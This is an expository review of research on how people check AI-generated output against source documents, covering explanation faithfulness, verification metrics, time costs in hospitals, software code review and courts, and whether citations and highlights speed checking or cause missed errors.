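# Checking AI output against documents: what it costs in human time, and whether explanations help

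## What does a person do when checking an AI's answer against a document?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. People use them for tasks such as extracting facts from documents, like the sample sizes and main results in scientific papers or the names and dates in contracts. The models work fast and are often right, but their errors tend to read as smoothly as their correct answers, so someone has to compare the output with the source, meaning the document or data behind it. Checking, or verification, means a person deciding whether the source supports the output.

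In a task that Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed for an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, a person clicks a tick or a cross beside each cell of a table that a model has filled in. For example, the model fills in five cells from a news article about the capercaillie, a large woodland grouse that lives in the Scottish Cairngorms: where the study took place, which digital technology the researchers used, what threatens the bird, the main finding, and the recommended actions.

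Some cells are easy to check. If the location cell reads "Alberta, Canada", a reader can cross it out after finding one mention of Scotland in the article. The main finding is harder to check. In the correct version, leaving carrion out for predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the incorrect version, the feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%. Both versions concern the right bird and remedy and give exact percentages, so a reader without the article has no good reason to prefer either.

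The checker's work on one cell runs through these steps:

1. Read the cell and work out what it claims.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on the claim.
3. Compare the two.
4. Decide: tick or cross.
5. If the cell is wrong, correct it.

Finding the relevant passage takes longer in a long document, and longest when the claim has no basis there. The checker can stop at a sentence that confirms the claim, but may have to read to the end to be sure that there isn't one. Comparing the answer with the source is harder when the answer condenses several paragraphs, as a list of threats does, because each item may need its own passage. Many experiments stop at the fourth step, and participants give only a verdict. Checking what a table says also does not ensure that the table is complete, since a cell that names two real threats to the bird will pass even if the article gives a third.

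### The kinds of help

The plainest help is the whole source, perhaps with a search box. It leaves every step to the checker.

A pointer directs the checker to a place in the source. Pointers include citations, quotes, highlights and retrieved passages, which a search program selects because their wording is close to the answer's. All of them should shorten the second step, finding the relevant passage, but the checker still has to compare and decide. A pointer can fail by leading to the wrong paragraph, or by leading to the right one but leaving out a later sentence that qualifies it. The second failure is hard to notice if the checker can see only the excerpt.

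A written explanation is model-generated text that explains why an answer is right or wrong. It should shorten the comparing and the deciding, since a model has already compared the answer with the evidence and drawn a conclusion. It may also quote the source, which helps the checker find the relevant passage. Irons and colleagues connect this to an older distinction in research on people working with automation, between machines that gather information and machines that recommend a decision. Retrieved passages are gathered information, while an explanation that ends in a verdict is a recommendation, which a checker in a hurry can accept without reading the source.

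Written explanations come in several forms, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared four of them:

- A justification after the fact is text that a model writes once the answer exists, arguing that the answer is correct.
- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. It can be long, with false starts and repeated calculations.
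- A summary of a trace is a shorter retelling of that text, which another model may write.
- A two-sided explanation sets out arguments for the answer and arguments against it, and leaves the checker to weigh them.

A justification for the incorrect finding about the grouse might explain that feeding keeps predators away from nests, so breeding success should improve. That reasoning could be sensible even though the figure of 35% appears nowhere in the article. Writing a two-sided explanation would at least require looking for an objection, and the missing figure is an obvious one.

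Most people who use commercial systems never see a raw reasoning trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. In Palod and colleagues' study, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. These justifications cannot be records of how R1 reached its answers, because V3 had no part in producing those answers. A person checking an answer may not be told that a different model wrote the justification.

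### Plausible, faithful, useful

Researchers judge explanations by at least three standards, and in practice an explanation can meet one but fail another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, defines them roughly as follows. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, understandable and convincing. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It is useful if it helps a person do something, such as decide correctly whether to accept the answer.

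Suppose the model wrote "Scotland" in the location cell and explained that the article places the study in the Cairngorms. That explanation is plausible, but the model may have learned in training that British capercaillie live in Scotland, and would have written "Scotland" even with the sentence about the Cairngorms deleted. In that case the explanation is unfaithful, but it still helps the checker, who can look up the sentence and tick the cell. Conversely, a table of scores showing how much each word of the article influenced the answer might be faithful but give the checker no help.

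Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input or the reasoning trace and observing the effect. For highlights that claim to show which words mattered, they delete the highlighted words and see whether the model becomes less confident in its answer. They also keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same. For free-text explanations, a common test described by Sun inserts a word into the input. If the insertion changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word. For reasoning traces, researchers alter the trace and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

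These tests do not all measure the same thing. When Sun trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness for reasoning traces, their scores on the other tests did not consistently improve. Anyone who claims that an explanation "is faithful" therefore needs to say which test they used.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on whether the checker has the source at hand. If the article is open, an explanation that is quite wrong about the model's inner workings can still lead the checker to the decisive paragraph. Without the article, the checker has little to go on besides the explanation, and fluent reasons that had nothing to do with how the model produced the answer can make it seem more credible than it should. Plausibility doesn't protect the checker in either case, because a plausible explanation can persuade them to accept a wrong answer. In research, people's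 ratings of how clear or convincing an explanation is measure its plausibility, and only their decisions show whether it was useful.

### Measuring a check

Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Its error rate, the share of answers that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 30%. Two people, Ana and Ben, check all ten. Ana works quickly. She accepts all seven right answers but catches only one of the three wrong ones. Ben takes twice as long and catches all three wrong answers, but he also rejects two right ones.

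| Measure | What it counts | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Total time divided by number of answers | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are correct | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Acceptance rate | Share of all answers ticked | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong answers crossed out | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| False rejections | Right answers crossed out | 2 fewer than Ben: 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
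| False trust | Share of ticked answers that are wrong | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but they make different mistakes. Two of the nine entries Ana accepted are false. Ben accepted no false entries but rejected two good ones. Ana's two mistakes are cases of overreliance, which means accepting AI answers that are wrong. She looks like the better checker if we compare only accuracy and time, because she took half as long as Ben.

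Accuracy hides the difference because it adds up two kinds of success. Write *e* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of right answers that the checker falsely rejects. Then:

- accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *d*
- acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)
- false trust = *e*(1 − *d*) ÷ acceptance rate

Accuracy weights the detection rate by the error rate *e*, so detection counts for less when errors are rarer. If the model's error rate fell to 5% and Ana and Ben kept their habits, her accuracy would rise to about 97%, even though she would still miss two in three errors. His would drop to about 73%, even though he would still catch them all. Someone who ticked every cell as correct without reading anything would score 95%.

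The acceptance rate can also be misleading. If three out of ten answers are wrong, a perfect checker accepts 70% of them, but so does a checker who rejects three right answers and accepts all the wrong ones.

Experimenters fix the error rate in advance, often well above a good model's. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI answers wrong, reasoning that with a nearly perfect model, false trust would be rare no matter what help people had. False trust rises with the error rate even when people check answers the same way, so figures from experiments with different error rates are not directly comparable.

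Their results include a real case of equal accuracy. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with no source to consult. People who saw a reasoning trace and people who saw a two-sided explanation both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The trace group accepted 76% of the right answers, and the two-sided group accepted 68%. Since half the answers were wrong, this means the trace group caught about 45% of the wrong answers and the two-sided group about 53%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact size of this gap of about eight percentage points is not very reliable.

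Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to interpret such pairs of numbers. It distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and their readiness to say "wrong". A checker who only becomes stricter will catch more errors but also reject more right answers. Help that improves judgement raises the detection rate without adding false rejections, or cuts false rejections without letting more errors through. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI in high-risk settings. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that apply it to people validating information extracted by an AI, a task similar to checking the capercaillie table. Changes to the information people received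 before the task and to the design of the task itself both affected how well they caught errors.

### Why a person checks at all

Part of the reason is professional liability. Irons and colleagues note that, after well-publicised misconduct cases involving lawyers and AI tools, policies appeared that make users responsible for the accuracy of generated answers. Similar practices exist in research and healthcare.

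The other part is legislation, and the European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text in force on human oversight. Companies that put a high-risk AI system on the market (providers) must build it so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that people may rely on the system's answers out of habit or too heavily, which the article calls automation bias. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

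Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it would not normally apply to a table of facts about a grouse. It also sets no detection rate or minimum time per item. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and they question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead. Enabling awareness is easier, since a provider can put a warning in a manual without knowing how many errors its readers will miss. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's privacy watchdog, cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

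The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The duties were postponed partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

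## How much human time does checking cost, and when does it hold up the work?

Laboratory experiments can time a single check to the second, but checking is harder to time at work, where people mix it with other tasks. Most of the usable workplace timings come from hospitals, where software logs when a clinician opens a message and when the reply goes out.

A large Dutch academic hospital let clinicians use GPT-4 drafts when replying to patients' messages. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians saw the patient's question with the draft and could edit the draft or start from a blank page, but they could not send the draft directly. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases the final reply matched less than a tenth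 of the draft's wording.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least a tenth of the wording kept | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, almost all of it replaced | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

(The times are medians, so the stages do not add up to the totals.)

When clinicians started from a usable draft, they spent 14 seconds less writing than when they started from a blank page, but 19 seconds longer reading before they began to write. The four-second difference in total time could easily be chance. The comparison is rough because clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft, and those who picked the blank page could still see the draft on screen. The median reply was 54 words from a usable draft and 34 from a blank page, so patients got more text for about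 the same amount of a clinician's time. It is unknown whether patients wanted longer replies.

Tai-Seale and colleagues compared physicians who had access to AI drafts with a control group who did not, using data on 10,679 replies in primary care. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. Many felt that their burden had eased, but the measured time savings were inconsistent, so a clinician's sense of relief is weak evidence that the work took less time.

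### Notes, data tables and proofs

The results are somewhat better for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observed 169 consultations in person by nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it, including the time to read, edit and copy the draft into the record. The total time per patient, from preparation to finished note, hardly changed (13.7 against 13.2 minutes), but clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient. Tan and colleagues chose experienced users, who should benefit most from the tool, and did not time the checking separately.

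*For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that researchers rarely measure editing time. It cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The Singapore clinicians spent that long on all their documentation for a patient, so editing time must vary a great deal between settings. The paper also gives a reason to keep checking, since human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes because the clinician has to remember something that isn't on the page.

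*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* uses word counts to compare the tool's time with the doctors' time. The tool wrote 248 notes in 41 minutes, at about ten seconds each. Reading them all would take about 3.1 hours. Doctors also added 18,140 words, which would take nearly six hours to type at the study's speed of 52 words a minute. Reading and typing together would take about nine hours, compared with 17.4 hours to type the finished notes from scratch, so on these figures the tool roughly halves the doctors' work. The reading estimate may well be low, since it assumes an ordinary reading pace and leaves no time to recall what the patient said.

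The largest study of AI scribes did find a modest saving, even after the time spent checking. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, or about 3% of the day.

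The contrast between producing and checking is sharper for researchers who extract data from published trials. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude took 89 seconds per trial to do a job that typically takes a person 15 to 20 minutes. It got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, about 5%, and most of the errors concerned numbers of participants. The 89 seconds do not include the time needed to find those errors. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial that timed people extracting data with and without a model's help. They took 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. All the extractions were correct in both conditions, but there were only 20 of them. The two studies used different tasks, so their times are not directly comparable, but producing an answer ten times faster clearly does not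 necessarily make the whole job ten times faster.

Checking can take longer than producing the output. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes how two models helped settle a question, open since 2012, about a machine-learning algorithm. Developing the solution took roughly two weeks and more than a hundred queries, while verifying it took over a month. This is a single case, and an extreme one, because a proof has to be right at every step.

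Data on how long lawyers take to check AI-generated research is hard to find. The best evidence on their checking is a count of the times it failed, given at the end of this section.

### What happens when output doubles

Suppose a model fills in 100 tables a week and a check takes six minutes. One colleague with ten hours a week can check them all. In general, a team can check everything as long as

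number of items × minutes per check ≤ minutes available.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, states the same condition for science as a whole, where the items are papers and the minutes are those that reviewers and readers spend checking them. Ma adds that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work.

Now the model's output doubles to 200 tables a week, and the colleague still has ten hours. Something has to give:

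- **The queue grows.** Another 100 tables join it every week. After ten weeks 1,000 are waiting, and a new one will wait ten weeks for its turn.
- **Checks get shorter.** Each table gets three minutes instead of six.
- **Work passes unchecked.** The colleague checks 100 tables properly and nobody reads the rest.

Undetected errors can grow faster than output. Say 5% of the tables are wrong and a six-minute check catches 80% of those. Before the doubling, five tables a week were wrong and one slipped through. If the team now leaves half the tables unread, ten are wrong and the colleague catches four, so six slip through, six times as many as before. If the colleague instead rushes through all 200 and catches 60% of the errors, four slip through. In this example, checking every table quickly misses fewer errors than checking half of them carefully, as long as the quick check catches more than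 40% of errors, although a team that chooses its sample well could leave unread the tables least likely to be wrong.

Faster production also brings diminishing returns. If a job takes ten minutes and two of them are checking, a model that does the other eight minutes' work instantly makes the job at most five times faster. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, generalises this. In the model, a task consists of *E* decisions, and human effort *H* is

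*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

where ν is the share of decisions that are new to the AI, so that a person has to specify them, and the other three terms are the effort per decision of checking the output, correcting it and splitting up the task. A better AI shrinks the numbers in the bracket. In Liang's simulations, a more capable system brought human effort down from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision on tasks of equal novelty. But a task twice as long still took twice the effort.

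Liang acknowledges that this result mostly follows from the assumption that every decision takes a little human effort, since the total must then grow with the number of decisions. If a machine can test the output against a clear criterion, as with code that has good tests or a formal proof, checking effort may stop growing with length. An AI that learned a person's intentions during the task could also break this pattern. Most document checking has no such test. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in an article, but deciding whether a summary of the article is fair usually takes judgement.

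### A company that doubled its output

The best-measured case is software development. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally review before anyone merges them into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

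The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-authored work.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
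| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The true delay may be larger, because late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for many of them.

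Reviewers also probably read less closely as they had more changes to review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading.

More work also went through with no human review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. By the same rough calculation, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before, but output grew faster.

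The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change after it has been merged, stayed flat or fell slightly. Authors also didn't open bug fixes unusually often in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It is much weaker evidence that the new mix of reviews catches as many errors as the old one did. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault serious enough to undo, so reverts miss bugs that no customer has run into yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used its AI label more often on safer changes. Nobody knows how many of the merged changes were wrong, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. The revert rate would look the same whether the automated reviewers were catching what people used to catch or the lost human reviews had never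 caught much.

The code review case applies only partly to documents. A code reviewer and someone checking a table both compare a plausible piece of work with a standard, under time pressure, and both can approve it without reading it. But tests catch some errors in code before a person looks, and users report others later. An incorrect percentage in a table about grouse does not crash anything, so it may go unnoticed for years. Code reviewers also spend time judging design and teaching each other the codebase, which is separate from finding errors. The queueing problem should therefore also occur with documents, but the flat revert rate is much less reassuring for them.

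The company was also unusual in having no limit on spending for AI tools and a public target, but developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Many reported a heavier burden, and interviewees connected it with shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. People who are falling behind may be more likely to use such tools, so the tools may still help, but they had evidently not removed the bottleneck.

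In open-source projects, strangers can send changes to volunteers, which raises the question of who should check them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were open to AI-written changes but wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. Without these, the reviewer has to do the author's work. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. 74% of those policies required human involvement.

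### Does it pay to skip the check?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the economy on this imbalance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. Early uses of AI, such as chat and short code, did well partly because a person could check the result in seconds. As AI systems take on longer tasks, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the runaway risk zone and expect firms to enter it because each firm gains by doing so.

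An example with invented numbers shows why. Checking a report costs a firm $300 of staff time. Without a check, there is a 2% chance of an error that costs the firm $10,000, an expected loss of $200, so the firm saves money by skipping the check. But if the same error also costs the firm's customers $15,000, the expected loss to everyone is $500, and the check is worth doing. Economists call the customers' share an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make the firm pay for it.

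They also doubt two obvious remedies. Using one AI to check another can create false confidence if both miss the same errors. Training more human checkers gets harder once AI does the junior work that used to train experts.

The software company partly fits the theory. Output grew faster than human checking, and management let part of it through without a human reviewer, though most of it got an automated review. The hidden damage that the theory predicts did not show up in the available measures, but this doesn't refute the theory, which also predicts that the damage stays hidden for a while. A fair test would need a later audit of the code that no human reviewed.

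The Dutch hospital's software made clinicians open every reply before sending it, so they could not simply let drafts through. They spent time reading the drafts, saved no time overall, and ignored the draft in 42% of replies. Time-consuming checking can reduce the use of AI as well as encourage unchecked use. Which of these happens depends a lot on whether people can skip the check.

The time needed for checking is also less fixed than the theory suggests. After Wang's proof was finished, newer models helped to simplify it. The new counterexample has 2,500 data points instead of 10³⁰, and a program now verifies every finite calculation exactly. Ma proposes a way to make research papers easier to check too. The author would map the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions once, so that each reader could check one link at a time. So far the map is a prototype, with no measured time saving.

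### Verification debt

Work that goes through unchecked may still need a check later. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, use "verification debt" to mean the checking that people must still do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. The debt can exist even if the claim is true, and it begins when someone builds on the claim rather than when the AI writes it. If a model enters 35% as the rise in the grouse's breeding success, the figure does little harm in a draft table marked "unchecked". Once a colleague averages it with results from other studies, and a conservation plan cites the average, a correction has to be made in all three documents.

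Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that delay makes the eventual check more work, because people forget where a figure came from and which assumptions it rested on. They recommend fixed points in a project where someone either checks the claims the next step depends on or openly accepts the risk. They don't recommend verifying every sentence, because that would bring research to a halt. In one of their examples, from mathematics, experts were still working through a long AI-generated manuscript on a famous problem when OpenAI released more than 700 other manuscripts, some of which it later revised or withdrew.

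Treating unchecked work as a debt is useful for deciding what to check first, but the idea is much less developed as a measurement. A financial debt has a known size, but nobody knows how much trouble an unchecked claim will cause until someone checks it, and most unchecked claims from a good model will turn out to be right and cause none. Celik and Al-Hashimi offer a commentary without data. The software company is a natural place to look for such a debt, since it merged thousands of changes without human review and then built on them. Ten months after the target was set, reverts and follow-up fixes showed no sign of resulting problems, though that may be too soon for them to appear.

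### Invented citations in court

In court filings, unchecked AI errors have consequences quickly, because an opponent or a judge has a reason to look up the citations. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, says it covers fake citations and other content that generative AI invented. In June, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the database held about 1,600 examples from 35 countries. By 17 November 2026 it held more than 2,000, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026),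 from the Free Law Project, which builds free tools for looking up cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons: many inventions go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. We can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many filings used AI and had correct citations. Part of the growth may come from judges looking harder.

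Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a precedent. Lawyers should know how, and finding out whether a case exists is one of the quickest checks, although finding out whether it supports the argument means reading it. Charlotin's data point to time pressure as one factor, but it is a poor explanation for what a Louisiana lawyer did in a case The Straits Times describes. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

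In the economic example, the firm skipped its check because it knew the odds and found the risk worth taking. This lawyer told the court he had believed the output was accurate. A higher fine or a faster way to look up cases would do little to make someone check output they already believe is accurate.

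## Do citations, quotes and highlights make checking faster?

To check an answer, a reader has to find the right place in the source, and a citation, quote or highlight should shorten that search. Researchers have built several kinds of these aids and measured how long checking takes with some of them. They have also found that the aids can make an answer look more reliable than it is, so the time saved has to be considered alongside the errors missed.

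### References to a table of data

Pointing is easiest when the source is a table, because every fact has its own cell. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, describe an early method called SymGen and test it on summaries of basketball games. The statistics for one game fill about 640 fields, such as the visiting team's city or a player's points. The method has four steps:

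1. The model receives the names and values of all the fields.
2. It writes the summary, but puts the name of a field wherever a fact belongs. Instead of "Portland", it writes a reference to the field "visitor.city".
3. An ordinary program replaces each reference with the value in that field.
4. The reader sees normal text. Hovering over a number brings up the name of its field and highlights the cell in the table.

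A program copies the values, so the model can't mistype a score, but it can name the wrong field. Three of the researchers judged the references in summaries of 20 games and found more than 99% correct. A cruder method, which searches the data for any field with a matching value, got fewer than half right, presumably because a number like 30 appears in many fields.

Sixty people recruited online then checked summaries against the table. Each person checked four, two with references and two without, and each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. To plant an error, the researchers picked a reference at random and replaced it with a reference to another field whose value differed by no more than two. One practice example listed 38 points for Stephen Curry, who had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it came from the field for his team's three-point shooting percentage.

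People took 1.98 minutes to reach a verdict with the references and 2.50 minutes without them, so they needed about 20% less time with the references. They were equally likely to find the errors in both cases. Afterwards, 83% agreed that the references had made the task easier.

Saving time without missing more errors is a good result, but SymGen made the planted errors easy to catch. Each was a reference to the wrong field, and the pop-up label shows the field's name, so anyone who hovered over every number had a good chance of catching them. Even so, the references didn't raise the detection rate. The errors that SymGen leaves in real use may be harder to see. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that the words around a correct reference can still be wrong. For example, if a summary says that a player led his team with 30 points, the link confirms the 30 points but not that he led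 the team.

### One sentence at a time

Most documents have no fields to refer to, and the evidence for a claim may lie in several sentences far apart. Systems that pick evidence usually show a fixed set of sentences, which can be too small for the reader to decide or so large that it wastes their time. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) instead rank all the available sentences and let the reader stop when they have seen enough.

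One of their examples is the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. To refute it, a reader needs one sentence saying that *Telos* is by the band Forevermore and another saying that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. If a program ranks sentences by how closely their wording resembles the claim's, as with the retrieved passages in the CSIRO experiment, it may put two sentences about the album at the top and the one about Indianapolis far down the list. In the version that worked best, a language model first picks the most informative sentence, then repeatedly picks the one that adds most to those already chosen.

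Five computer science students tried this on 100 claims. They revealed sentences from the ranked list one by one, while the fixed set showed them everything a model had selected and they couldn't ask for more.

| | Ranked list | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences read per claim | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| No decision | 5% | 23% |

The students read 36% fewer sentences with the ranked list. On average 1.88 sentences would have been enough, so they read only a little more than they needed. Most of the difference in correct verdicts comes from claims they couldn't decide on, probably because the fixed set often lacked a necessary sentence. So the result supports letting readers request extra sentences more than it supports any improvement in their judgement.

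Five students from one university are far too few to show how large the saving would be for other people. The saving in minutes may also differ from the saving in sentences, because pausing to decide after every sentence takes time. The hardest case, claims with too little evidence for a verdict, is largely missing. Alt and colleagues left these out when they took claims from FEVER, a large collection used in fact-checking research, because no ranking of evidence could be right for them. Checkers at work meet such claims whenever a model has made something up, and no sentence on the list will then settle whether the claim is true.

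### Faster, with more missed errors

The clearest saving in time came with a clear loss. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, studied highlights that link an answer to facts in the question. (HoT stands for highlighted chain of thought, and a chain of thought is a step-by-step answer.) They make the highlights like this:

1. The model receives eight worked examples in which key facts carry numbered tags. A key fact is one without which nobody could answer the question.
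2. The model repeats the new question and tags its key facts.
3. It writes a step-by-step answer and puts the matching tag around each fact that comes from the question.
4. A program turns the tags into coloured highlights, so that a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

The researchers chose 120 tagged answers to arithmetic and reading problems, half of them wrong. They made a copy of each answer without the tags, so the two versions differed only in the highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes per answer.

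| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut the time by about a quarter and lowered the detection rate by 17 percentage points. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but acceptance rose three times as much for wrong answers. Individual results varied a lot. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough calculation suggests that the drop in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small rise in acceptance of right answers could be.

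Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right more than half the time, and they estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy over a whole dataset. Their figures support this if fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong. But accuracy doesn't show which mistakes people make, as with Ana and Ben, and people with highlights would accept more wrong answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, then at the rates in the table, people with highlights would reject 140 right answers and accept 45 wrong ones. Without highlights, they would reject 191 right answers and accept 28 wrong ones.

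The tagging also made the models more accurate, by two or three percentage points on most types of task. This helps but may not be enough. If it cut wrong answers from 100 to 75, people with highlights would still miss about 34 of them. The study used models from 2024, so current ones may gain less from tagging and make different errors.

Detection fell here and not with SymGen, plausibly because the errors were in different places. In the basketball study, the mistake was in the reference itself, so following the pointer exposed it. An answer to an arithmetic problem can take every number correctly from the question and then subtract where it should add. A student who traces the coloured numbers back confirms that they match the question, and may feel that they have checked the whole answer. Nobody tested this explanation, and the studies differ in other ways, including the time limit.

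The highlights also pointed to parts of a question only a few lines long, which the students could read in full. Pointers to passages in a forty-page report might save much more time, but we can't tell from this experiment how much, or how many errors people would miss as a result.

### Do people follow the pointers?

The participants in these studies had to judge each answer. Most people who read a chatbot's answer don't have to, and a citation may reassure them even if they never look at it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence) tested this with about 300 people recruited online. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10.

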